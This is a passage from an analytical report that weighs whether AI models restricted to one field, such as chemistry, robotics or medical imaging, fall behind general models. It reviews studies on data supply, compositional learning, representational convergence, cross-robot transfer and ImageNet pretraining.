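A restricted model that generates all its data needs 1 + k times the compute of an identical model that is given the same data, where k is the compute used to generate the data divided by the compute used to train on it. If k is constant, so is this factor. For self-play k may be large, because the program often examines many positions before each move. Evaluating a position takes about a third of the compute needed to train on it, so a program that evaluates 300 positions per move has a k of about 100. For a simulator that uses a fixed amount of compute per token, k shrinks as the model grows, because training on each token takes more compute while generating it does not.

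Physics simulators work in a similar way where scientists know the governing equations, as with the simulated particle jets of Uslu and colleagues. But a model trained on simulated data can learn only the physics built into the simulator. If the simulator simplifies turbulence or friction, the model will approach the simulator's behaviour instead of nature's, and unlimited simulated data won't correct the difference. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules define the game completely.

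Formal mathematics and programming are similar to Go in this respect. Software can check a proof, or run a program against tests, as often as a developer's computing budget allows. Choosing what to train on is harder, since a model could generate endless correct theorems unlike anything a mathematician would want to prove.

Other fields depend on measurement. Laboratories can synthesise new compounds and telescopes can photograph more sky, so these fields can collect more data by spending more on instruments. Their data may still grow too slowly, since few laboratories can double their total every year. For some kinds of measurement, spending helps very little. Nobody can take more weather readings from 1950, and data on a rare disease is limited by the number of patients who have it.

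Data limits are strictest in fields that rely on a fixed human record, such as the surviving texts of an extinct language or the documents of a past century. In active fields that depend on human writing, such as law, the data grows only as fast as people write. A restricted model in these fields can be trained on repeated or reworked versions of the existing data, while a general model can also draw on related languages, periods or legal systems.

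This pattern is fairly favourable to the STEM AI proposal, because proofs, programs and well-understood physics are among the subjects least likely to run out of data. Experimental chemistry and biology would be harder to include, because the restricted model could get more data there only as new measurements are made.

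## When other fields contain structure that the target field needs

A field could be hard to learn from its own data alone, even if that data were unlimited. Some of its skills may depend on simpler ones that rarely appear separately in its data, or its patterns may be easier to recognise in other fields. A general model would then have an advantage that neither spare capacity nor a shortage of field data could explain.

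### Learning a hard task through its parts

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show how this could happen. The task uses parity, which is whether a set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is hard for a neural network to learn because knowing only some of the relevant digits doesn't help. If the answer depends on 16 digits, a network that has found 15 of them does no better than guessing.

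Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit stood for a different group of four task bits, whose positions the network had to discover. In what Michaud and colleagues call an atomic task, only one control bit was on, and the answer was the parity of its group. In the composite task, all four control bits were on, and the answer was the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups.

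Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on an equal mixture of the four atomic tasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 × 10^9 examples, most of them within 2 × 10^8. When they trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within 2 × 10^9 examples. These networks saw at least as many composite examples as the networks trained on the mixture, only a fifth of which was composite.

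There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that has learned the atomic tasks can compute the parity of each group, so it only has to combine the four results. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes those results and the second combines them. In line with this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task from the mixture, and they learned much more slowly. They still did better than the networks trained on composite examples alone, so the atomic tasks must also help in some other way.

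The restricted networks lacked a series of easier steps that training could follow. They had enough information, because in principle the 16 positions can be identified from fewer than a hundred random examples by solving simultaneous equations. Both kinds of network could eventually reach zero loss, but the restricted ones need more compute, and the experiment doesn't establish an upper limit on how much more.

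Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that the effect may be much weaker on real problems. The atomic tasks are exact pieces of the composite one, and the restricted dataset contains no easy examples, whereas most real fields have some. A chemistry dataset can include small molecules and textbook exercises, so a developer could supply many of the intermediate steps without leaving the field. The developer would need general data only for steps missing from the field's own data, such as arithmetic in a dataset of only molecular structures. The experiment also didn't test the effect of scale, so it can't show whether the advantage grows.

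### Convergent representations

Fields may also share structure because they describe the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Their evidence comes from representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each input. Two networks can use very different numbers, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and found each image's 10 nearest neighbours according to a vision model, then each caption's 10 nearest neighbours according to a language model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that match, from 0 to 1. Better language models had higher scores. Among 78 vision models, those that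 did well on many tasks had more similar representations than the weaker ones did.

Huh and colleagues suggest that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them, and that larger networks are better at finding the best one. They also think that networks favour simple solutions, and that this preference strengthens as networks grow.

For an idealised world, they derive the shared representation mathematically. Some training methods teach a network which observations tend to occur together. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the similarity between its representations of two observations, a and b, becomes

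f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together in time, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If every event has exactly one image and one description, these probabilities are the same for images and text, and so are the learned similarities. Real observations are less complete, since a caption may leave out the lighting and a belief in free speech is hard to show in a photograph.

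The hypothesis has opposite implications for restricted models. Huh and colleagues argue that if images and text lead to the same representation, sentences should help to train a vision model, though a word and a pixel may not help equally. But a restricted model with enough data of its own should then reach that representation too. Similarly, they suggest that the main benefit of data pairing images with text might be that models need fewer examples. In that case, convergence would be a reason to expect general data to matter mostly when field data are scarce.

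Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that perform many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of the world.

### How much do the representations really agree?

The highest alignment score between language and vision models in the 2024 experiments was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this means strong or weak agreement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that network size inflates some measures of similarity. Wider networks look more alike by chance when the test has few examples, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match.

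To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions many times and rescaled the scores so that chance-level similarity counted as zero. The correction reduced the correlation between one standard measure of overall geometry and language-model ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly match in which things they represent as neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

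Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement extends to fine detail. In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car might be any other car. In a much larger collection, a vision model might match the car to one in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the alignment score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, although pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still agreed. Better language models had tended to align more closely with vision, but this trend levelled off among recent models.

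The two critiques are compatible. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1 percent, and when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 percent in larger collections, agreement held steady. Text and image models therefore seem to share broad categories but not fine detail. Broad categories are probably not what a specialist model in a data-rich field needs most. A chemistry model has to distinguish two molecules that differ by a single atom, and it gains little from knowing that both are solvents.

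Other researchers are more confident. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what models are converging towards. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports a more practical test, on models that predict how a visual scene will change. For several pairs of good models, a simple mapping from one model's representations to the other's preserved the ability to plan. But its hypothesis concerns models that learn the same environment, so the paper doesn't show that data from another field would help.

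### Scientific models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) looked for convergence among the representations of 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. The more accurately a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. The representations of models that read molecules as strings of characters also aligned with those of models that receive the three-dimensional positions of atoms. General language models, given the same strings, aligned with the three-dimensional models about as well as the specialised string models did.

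Most of these models are domain-restricted, so a model can evidently learn much of this shared structure without general data. The result for language models suggests that text also contains some of it. However, a language model with similar representations may still predict energies less accurately than a specialist model.

The agreement also depended on training data. In Edamadaka and colleagues' tests on familiar kinds of material, models with the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture did. On large molecules unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that left out important information. Strong agreement can therefore mean that models are missing the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current materials models are "not yet foundational" and need more diverse data.

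MACE-OFF, a model trained on small molecules, shows what might go wrong with narrow training. It predicted energies well on a standard set of small molecules, but its representations did not resemble those of other strong models. Orb V3, a family of models trained on materials, did much better on a more varied set of molecules. Edamadaka and colleagues infer that MACE-OFF had learned a solution that works only within a narrow range. But MACE-OFF has less than a fifth of Orb V3's parameters, so its size may be part of the explanation. Size may also explain part of the success of UMA Medium, which trained on five datasets but is nearly nine times the size of the next-largest materials model.

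### A theorem about generalists and specialists

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves that a general model can match every specialist under certain conditions. The proof assumes a finite set of possible states of the world, each of which determines how likely different texts are. A model may merge some of these states, which means treating them as identical. The lowest loss it can reach is

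L = H + J

H is the irreducible loss, and J is the excess loss from merging states that require different predictions. J is zero only if the merged states never require different predictions in the training text.

For example, suppose chemistry texts distinguish substance A from B and C, while cookery texts distinguish B from C. A chemistry specialist can merge B and C without loss on chemistry. A general model must keep all three apart to have zero excess on the mixture of texts. The excess on the mixture is an average of the excesses in the two fields, and neither can be negative, so if the average is zero, both are zero. The general model therefore predicts chemistry text as well as any specialist, and it predicts cookery text better than the chemistry specialist does.

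Within chemistry, the general model only matches an ideal specialist, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a gap to open there. The theorem also assumes that the general model has already learned the whole mixture perfectly. Broader data contain more distinctions, and a network too small to represent them all must have some excess loss. The theorem also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of every distinction it represents. It doesn't cover whether training would produce such a model or how much compute that would take, which the compute multiplier measures.

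The guarantee is also much weaker for a model that is only nearly perfect. If chemistry is 1 percent of the mixture, an excess of 0.5 on chemistry adds only 0.005 to the excess on the whole. Another of Dalla Riva's theorems shows which distinctions a model is likely to lose first. If complexity has a cost β, separating two merged groups is worthwhile only when

G > β × h

G is the resulting reduction in loss, averaged over all the training text, and h measures how much complexity the separation adds. When chemistry is 1 percent of the data, a distinction that matters only in chemistry has a G one hundredth as large as it would if all the data were chemistry. A general model might therefore lose a distinction that a chemistry model would keep, much as rare features lose out in the small networks of Huang and colleagues. Dalla Riva cautions that real training does not necessarily minimise this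 combination of loss and complexity.

### Telling the three accounts apart

Shared structure is the third explanation for a general model's relative performance, after network capacity and the supply of field data. The table compares the three explanations' predictions for a general model and a restricted model of the same size, trained on the same amount of field data.

| Account | With unlimited field data | With limited field data | Which other data help |
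|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The general model starts behind, catches up as models grow, and then stays level | The same | None, but they do less harm in larger models |
| Data budget | No lasting difference | A gap opens once field data run out | Any data that can partly replace the missing field data |
| Shared structure | The general model keeps a lead | The general model keeps a lead, which may be larger | Only data from fields that overlap with the target |

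All three could operate at once. The last two are hard to tell apart when field data are limited, because other data can replace field data only if both kinds of data have something in common. The clearest difference between the last two is whether the general model keeps its lead when field data are unlimited.

To test this, researchers could choose a field where they can generate as much data as they need, such as simulated chemistry. They would train three models at each of several sizes: one restricted to that field, one that also learns from an unrelated field, and one that also learns from a related field. They would run the experiment twice, once with unlimited field data and once with a limit of perhaps 1 billion tokens.

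With the constants from the earlier worked example, that limit would begin to hold back the restricted model at about 3 × 10^17 operations. Repeating the data could delay a serious gap until the budget is more than 100 times larger, so the runs should extend to at least 10^21 operations.

The researchers would need to compare the models at the same number of field tokens to learn whether the other data help or interfere. They would also need to compare them at the same total compute to learn whether any help justifies the extra training, and to obtain the compute multiplier.

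If related and unrelated data both cause a deficit in the general model that disappears as the models grow, capacity is the main factor. If the models differ only after the limited field data run out, the data budget explains the gap. Shared structure is the best explanation if related data, but not unrelated data, give the general model a lead that persists in the largest models even with unlimited field data.

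Earlier experiments cover only parts of this design. Sedova and colleagues found that English did not improve performance on German when German was plentiful, but they compared models with equal training budgets, so English might still have helped if added to the same amount of German. The particle-jet results of Uslu and colleagues look more like evidence of shared structure, but their models were very small and were never trained on data from an unrelated field.

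Another useful experiment would be to train a restricted model on easy examples from its own field before harder ones. If this removed the general model's lead, the missing steps would have been available within the field, and a developer could supply them without adding general data.

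## Robots and game-playing agents trained on many bodies and tasks

In robotics and video games, researchers can train one model on a single robot or game and another on many, then score both on the same task. A policy is a model that chooses actions, and its embodiment is the body it controls, including the joints, sensors and grippers. Robot data are scarce because most demonstrations need a real machine and a person to operate it, so a policy trained on one robot runs out of data much sooner than a model trained on web text.

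### The first general agents

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, an early attempt by DeepMind to cover many kinds of task with one network. DeepMind trained the 1.18-billion-parameter model on Atari games, simulated robots, a real arm that stacks blocks, image captions and ordinary text. The researchers turned all the data into tokens, including button presses and joint movements, and Gato learned to imitate recorded behaviour, much of it from specialist agents. On more than 450 of its 604 control tasks, Gato got at least halfway from random play to the expert's score.

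Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games, while a specialist model of the same size and design, trained only on Atari, did so on 44. On the seven games where the specialist fell short, the agents that produced the training data were also below human level. The 51 games supplied about 10 percent of Gato's training samples, and a second set of Atari games supplied another 10 percent. Gato probably had much less training on Atari than the specialist, as well as less capacity for each game, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

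Reed and colleagues expected a larger Gato to do better, but they kept the model small enough to control a robot arm in real time. They also trained versions with 79 million and 364 million parameters, and the larger models scored higher after training on the same number of tokens. Without Atari-only models at those sizes, we can't tell whether the gap between Gato and such models was closing.

Broad pretraining did not always help with new tasks either. Reed and colleagues held out four tasks, then fine-tuned the 364-million-parameter model on a few demonstrations of each. Pretraining on everything worked best for swinging up a pole and for a simulated assembly task. For a navigation task, pretraining on similar tasks was enough. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to beat every pretrained version.

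In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained models of 10 million to 200 million parameters on recorded play from 41 Atari games. The largest reached 126 percent of human level, averaged over the middle half of the games. Single-game specialists still did better, but they also used different learning methods. Larger models scored higher, both on the training games and on five new games after fine-tuning on 1 percent of the usual data. An alternative method that learns to estimate future rewards did not improve with size, and its larger versions did sharply worse on the new games. The benefit of scale for a general agent can therefore depend on the training method as well as the data.

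### Pooling data from many robots

In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) assembled 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot and trained policies on data from nine robot arms. They used two existing model designs, RT-1 with 35 million parameters and RT-2 with up to 55 billion. Policies trained on the pooled data have an X in their names. The table gives success rates for two robots that already had large datasets of their own, one of which was tested at two sites.

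| Test | RT-1, one dataset (35M) | RT-1-X, pooled data (35M) | RT-2-X, pooled data (55B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google Robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

At 35 million parameters, pooling lowered the success rate in all three tests, as expected from competition for capacity. The 55-billion-parameter policy recovered the loss, but on the Google Robot it needed about 1,600 times as many parameters to come within one percentage point of the specialist's success rate. On four of five small datasets, however, the 35-million-parameter pooled policy beat the method of the laboratory that collected the data, and its average success rate across all five was 50 percent higher.

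The two pooled policies differed in pretraining as well as size, because RT-2-X started from a model trained on web images and text. RT-1 is not strictly domain-restricted either, since its image component was pretrained on ordinary photographs. O'Neill and colleagues also ran a better-controlled comparison on the Google Robot, where all the 55-billion-parameter policies had the same web pretraining.

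| Policy | Unfamiliar objects and places | Skills missing from the Google Robot's data |
|---|---|---|
| 55B, Google Robot data only | 62% | 27.3% |
| 55B, pooled data | 61% | 75.8% |
| 55B, pooled data without the main WidowX dataset | 54% | 42.8% |
| 5B, pooled data | 30% | 14.5% |
| 5B, pooled data, with a short history of camera images | 52% | 44.4% |

Training on data from other robots barely changed how well the policy handled unfamiliar objects and places, but it nearly tripled the policy's success on skills that appeared in the WidowX data but not in the Google Robot's data. Much of that gain disappeared when the researchers removed the main WidowX dataset, which is good evidence that the policy learned the skills from the WidowX data.

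On the missing skills, the 55-billion-parameter policy scored 75.8 percent and the 5-billion-parameter policy with an image history scored 44.4 percent. O'Neill and colleagues plausibly conclude that larger models transfer more between robots. But they did not train a 5-billion-parameter policy on the Google Robot alone, so they cannot rule out that part of the rise came from a larger model being better at everything.

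Web pretraining had the largest effect. A 5-billion-parameter policy that started from random weights succeeded on 0 percent of the missing skills and 1 percent of the tests with unfamiliar objects and places. With web pretraining, the same design reached 48.7 and 47 percent. These tests depend on understanding instructions and recognising everyday objects, which models learn well from web data. The policy was also very large for the amount of robot data, so a small policy without web data might still succeed at familiar tasks.

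### When other robots get in the way

By the end of 2024, general agents could compete with some specialists across quite different tasks. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes one adapted language model that handled robot arms, navigation, games and computer interfaces, and beat or nearly matched systems built for only one of these uses. Several studies from 2026 compare one policy for all the robots with a separate policy for each, which is a narrower comparison but more useful here.

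*Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trained one controller for 12 humanoid bodies. This controller earned about 85 percent of the reward earned by specialist controllers, each trained on a single body. After further training on one body, it earned about 10 percent more than that body's specialist. The best controller was therefore one specialized for a single body, although its advantage came partly from the earlier shared training.

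*Being-H0.5* (2026) reports a similar ranking for robots that handle objects. Specialist policies did best in most categories, but a single policy for all the robots came close and sometimes won where the robots' tasks overlapped. Both kinds of policy were first pretrained on a large dataset centred on human activity. Without that pretraining, the shared policy fell well behind its specialist counterpart, so broad pretraining seems to make it easier for one network to control several bodies.

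Roboticists usually call interference "negative transfer", and some of it comes from bad data rather than a lack of capacity. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), pooling five sources of robot data lowered an ordinary policy's success rate on real robots by about 11 percentage points. When training gave less weight to ambiguous and low-quality examples, the drop was 3.3 points.

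*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found no penalty for pooling data across robots when all of it came from experts. When most demonstrations were poor, four-legged robots still benefited from one another's data, probably because they supplied the largest share of the data, but some other robots did worse than they would have if trained alone. This loss appeared only when the data was both poor and drawn from many different bodies.

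*Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) also found that matched data from different robots helped a new robot much more than added variety did, especially when the robots had different grippers. This resembles Ma and Narayanan's result that some information can be learned only from paired examples. The penalty for pooling can thus change a lot with the choice of data, even at a fixed model size. If the penalty grows or shrinks across generations of robot models, that might reflect changes in data selection more than scale.

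### Learning from videos of people

People can record themselves doing chores much more cheaply than they can operate robots. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether a robot policy can learn from these recordings by treating a person as one more kind of robot. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. Such models start from a network trained on images and text, then learn to produce robot movements.

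Kareer and colleagues recorded people repeating tasks with a camera on the head and sometimes one on each wrist. They collected three hours of video for each of three tasks and five hours for a fourth. Software tracked the people's hands in three dimensions and converted the motion into the format the robot uses for its grippers. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mixture of this video and robot data from the most similar task. Each test required something that only the human video had shown.

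| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are pass-or-fail rates from 20 to 40 attempts, so each could easily be off by 10 points. The other two are based on how many items ended up in the right place. The egg result is particularly clear, because the policy trained without human video could pick up eggs but put them in the cartons roughly at random.

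For the dresser and the eggs, human video worked about as well as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. It was less effective for clearing tables, where it roughly matched demonstrations from a different robot arm. On the two household tasks, the video improved both the robot's choice of the next step and its execution of that step.

Kareer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with more and less varied robot pretraining, using 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the available combinations of scene and task, and then adding data from other kinds of robot. Human video did not help at 0 and 25 percent. On the dresser task it gave no benefit up to 50 percent and may have done harm. The gains became substantial at 75 and 100 percent, and grew again with the other robots' data. The model's internal representations of human and robot activity also became more similar as pretraining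 became more varied.

Model size stayed the same throughout, so this effect comes from the data. When Kareer and colleagues say the transfer emerges with scale, they mean the scale and diversity of pretraining. The smaller fractions probably contained fewer demonstrations as well as fewer situations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

This result complicates the earlier calculation, which gave data from another field a fixed value, τ. Here, human video went from useless to very useful as pretraining broadened. If data from other fields behaves the same way, a general model benefits from each new source and also becomes better at using the next one, which could widen its lead over a restricted model.

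However, the policy with no robot pretraining could not use the human video, even though it had already learned from web images and text, so the difference came from broader training within robotics.

### More video, or a larger model

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of human video while keeping the robot data, which came from a real two-handed robot and a simulated kitchen, fixed. They trained on 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent of about 1,850 hours of first-person video. They tested two designs, a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's movements.

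With 100 times as much human video, the error in predicting where the real robot's wrists would move fell by about 20 percent for both designs. In the simulated kitchen, it fell by 15 percent for the first design and 10 percent for the second. Errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. Yuan and colleagues suggest that hand tracking is too imprecise for such small motions, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments when they touch an object.

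The effect on completed tasks was modest. After further training on data from the simulated kitchen, the first design's success rate rose from 38.3 to 43.8 percent and the second's from 39.6 to 45.4 percent. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so the gains are 13 and 14 extra successes. Either gain could be partly luck, though both designs improved.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the size of their networks. A vision-language-action model built on an 8-billion-parameter network gained about as much from extra human video as one built on a 4-billion-parameter network. The world-action model gained more from the video with a 14-billion-parameter network than with a 5-billion-parameter one, but those two networks came from different releases, so size may not explain the difference. The evidence that larger robot models gain more from human data is therefore much weaker than the evidence that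 more varied pretraining helps.

Kareer and colleagues probably saw larger gains because their human video showed the exact room, objects or rule that the robot data lacked. In the later study, the video showed a broad range of everyday activity, and the robot had its own demonstrations of the test tasks. Sedova and colleagues found a similar pattern in language, where English text improved a model's German only when German text was scarce.

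Other recent results are more favourable to human video. In *EWAM* (2026), pretraining on human video raised a policy's best success rate on 50 simulated tasks from 40.1 to 66.9 percent. The paper also compared two policies on a real robot, one pretrained on human data and the other on robot data. After further training on the same 60 robot and 30 human demonstrations, the first succeeded in 60 percent of attempts and the second in 40 percent. Because the further training was the same, this comparison measures the effect of the pretraining data more directly than the simulated one does.

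### One model of 26 games

Games allow a more controlled test, because researchers can give every game the same amount of data. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models on 26 Atari games. A world model predicts the next image and reward from recent images and actions, so researchers can train a policy on its predictions. Each game supplied 100,000 recorded steps, or about two hours of play.

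Kim first trained separate models for each game, ranging from 6 million to 300 million parameters. Larger models predicted better in 12 games, and size made little difference in six. In another six, including Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, larger models overfitted and predicted worse. In the last two, predictions got worse as the model grew, then improved at the largest size.

At a fixed size, a single model trained on all 26 games predicted each of four representative games worse than that game's specialist. But once the shared model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger, up to 1.2 billion parameters, did not worsen its predictions in any game.

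The shared model trained on 26 times as much data in total, which could explain the reduced overfitting without any benefit from variety. Kim tested this on a small scale by fixing the total at 100,000 steps. A model trained only on the maze game Amidar began to get worse between 12 and 24 layers. When half the data came from the shooting game Assault, predictions for Amidar kept improving up to 48 layers. Replacing Assault with Gopher, another game prone to overfitting, helped much less. Variety can therefore reduce overfitting without more data, but how much depends on the companion game.

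Kim reports that specialists remain "empirical lower bounds" on the prediction error, so the shared model has not overtaken them. To do so, it would have to beat each specialist at its best size, since a developer whose specialist overfits at 96 layers can use the 8-layer version. If the shared model eventually beats the specialists in games where they overfit, extra compute alone would not let those specialists catch up, and the compute multiplier would be infinite.

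Stronger weight decay helped large language models on small datasets and might also help the specialists. Kim used ordinary weight decay and no dropout, so better tuning might change the results in the games where larger specialists did worse.

Kim also trained policies inside the best specialist models, and the median policy recovered 77 percent of the expert's advantage over random play. Kim did not run a matching test with the shared model, so that model's effect on actual play is unknown.

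### How far this applies to data-rich sciences

General training helped robots most when their own data lacked something, such as a new kitchen, a rule for sorting eggs or a skill that only another robot had shown. When a robot had plenty of data for the task, the benefit was small or absent. The Google Robot, for example, scored 92 percent with a small specialist and 91 percent with a huge general policy. This result is probably the closest here to a data-rich science, such as weather modeling with decades of observations.

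Data from one robot is also unusually likely to help another, because two robot arms move similar objects under the same laws of physics. A human hand does many of the same jobs, yet human video did not reliably improve predictions of finger movement. Text and air pressure measurements have much less in common, so transfer between them should be weaker than transfer between robots.

General robot policies also benefit from language, which many scientific models don't need. A household robot has to understand a request and recognise a spice bottle, and it can learn to do both from web data. A model that predicts tomorrow's temperatures from today's receives no request, so the near-total failure of the 5-billion-parameter robot policy without web pretraining is weak evidence of how such a model would perform.

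The robot results are more relevant to sciences where each measurement is expensive, such as testing new materials. A restricted model may overfit there or lack examples of an important case, and related data could help a lot. But much of the useful variety in these experiments came from other robots, rooms and games. A developer could seek the same benefit by pooling many small chemistry datasets, and the model would still be restricted to chemistry.

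## From everyday photographs to medical and scientific images

Most medical image models are first trained on ordinary photographs, although X-rays and tissue slides look very little like them. The usual collection is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In supervised pretraining, a network learns to name each photograph's category. Self-supervised methods need no labels. One kind crops or recolours a photograph in two ways and trains the network to represent both versions similarly. Another hides patches of the image and trains the network to fill them in. After pretraining, the developer replaces the network's last layer with a new one for the target task and trains it on labelled scans, slides or telescope images.

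This second stage can be full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, or linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only the new layer. Linear probing therefore tests whether the features learned from photographs are already useful. Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics*, compared the two on ten tasks with retinal images. They scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Four models averaged 0.800 to 0.830 with fine-tuning and 0.761 to 0.787 with linear probing. A frozen general model is therefore at a disadvantage when compared with a fully fine-tuned specialist.

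Many well-known medical models started from photographs in this way, so they are adapted specialists and not domain-restricted.

### From little benefit to more

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfusion* that pretraining on ImageNet hardly helped with medical images. They trained two standard networks of about 23 million parameters and four simpler ones of 1 to 9 million, with and without pretraining. With about 250,000 retinal photographs, pretraining raised the AUROC of ResNet-50, one of the standard networks, from 0.964 to 0.967. It made almost no difference to the simpler networks, which scored about 0.96 either way. Results on 223,000 chest X-rays were mixed, but *HistoTransfer* (2021) reports that Ke and colleagues found ImageNet pretraining significantly improved results on X-rays.

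Pretraining mattered more when labelled images were scarce. The table gives ResNet-50's AUROC on the retinal task. The middle column is for networks initialized using only the scale of the pretrained weights, a method explained below.

| Labelled retinal images | Random weights | Pretrained scale only | Full ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | not reported | 0.946 |
| 10,000 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
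| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| 100,000 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.960 |

Part of the gap at 5,000 images came from using too large a network. A network about a third of the size reached 0.936 when trained from random weights, recovering more than half of what ResNet-50 lost without ImageNet pretraining.

Two years later, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, reported larger gains from larger models. Their networks had 24 million to 380 million parameters, and the smallest was about the size of Raghu and colleagues' largest. They pretrained on ImageNet, on a 14-million-image version of it, or on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million photographs. The largest network pretrained on JFT beat an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by 1.2 points of AUROC on mammograms, 1.2 points on chest X-rays and 5.3 points of accuracy on skin conditions.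 It matched the ResNet-50's results with 62, 41 and 30 percent of the labelled data, respectively.

The gains were larger on images from other clinics, at 1.5, 1.9 and 6.3 points. Replacing ImageNet with JFT accounted for 0.6, 1.3 and 0.9 points of those gains. Most of the improvement on skin images therefore came from the larger network and changes to its design. The 14-million-image collection also worked about as well as JFT, which suggests that adding ever more photographs has limited value for medicine.

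In *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classifications*, Azizi, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet, on about 454,000 unlabelled skin images, or on ImageNet followed by the skin images. They fine-tuned all of the networks on the same labelled cases. The networks pretrained only on skin images are domain-restricted.

| Network | Parameters | Photographs only | Skin images only | Both |
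|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 62.6% | 63.7% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-152, double width | 233 million | 66.4% | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, quadruple width | about 375 million | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.6% |

The restricted networks matched or beat those pretrained only on photographs, using fewer than half as many pretraining images. Adding photographs to the skin images made no clear difference in the smallest network but helped the two larger ones. This is some evidence that restricted models fall behind as networks grow. However, the middle-sized network gained the most, some of these scores varied by almost a point between runs, and the combined networks had an extra stage of pretraining. On chest X-rays, no choice of pretraining data changed the AUROC by more than 0.004 at any network size.

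The same group extended this work with REMEDIS, a method that trains a network first on JFT, then on unlabelled medical images, and then fine-tunes it. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) tested it on six tasks with networks as large as the double-width ResNet-152. Adding the unlabelled medical images raised AUROC from 0.891 to 0.902 for swelling of the central retina, from 0.816 to 0.833 for chest X-rays, and from 0.916 to 0.954 for cancer in lymph-node slides. For mammograms it added only 0.001. When the researchers tested the lymph-node model, without retraining, on patients with a different cancer, the gain was larger, from 0.791 to 0.876.

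Scale explains only part of the change since 2019, because the comparison changed as well. Raghu and colleagues tested whether ImageNet pretraining was better than none. Mustafa and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more photographs could beat ordinary ImageNet pretraining, and the main REMEDIS comparison was between JFT pretraining alone and JFT pretraining followed by an extra medical stage. Neither later study included a large network trained only on medical images, so their results can't provide a compute multiplier for a restricted model. They do show that general pretraining could help more than the 2019 experiments suggested.

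### Features, optimisation and data volume

A pretrained network might do better because it reuses features from photographs, because its weights are easier to train, or because it has seen more images. Raghu and colleagues separated the first two explanations. For each layer, they measured the mean and variance of the pretrained weights, then drew random weights with the same mean and variance. This removed everything the network had learned about photographs but kept the typical size of its weights.

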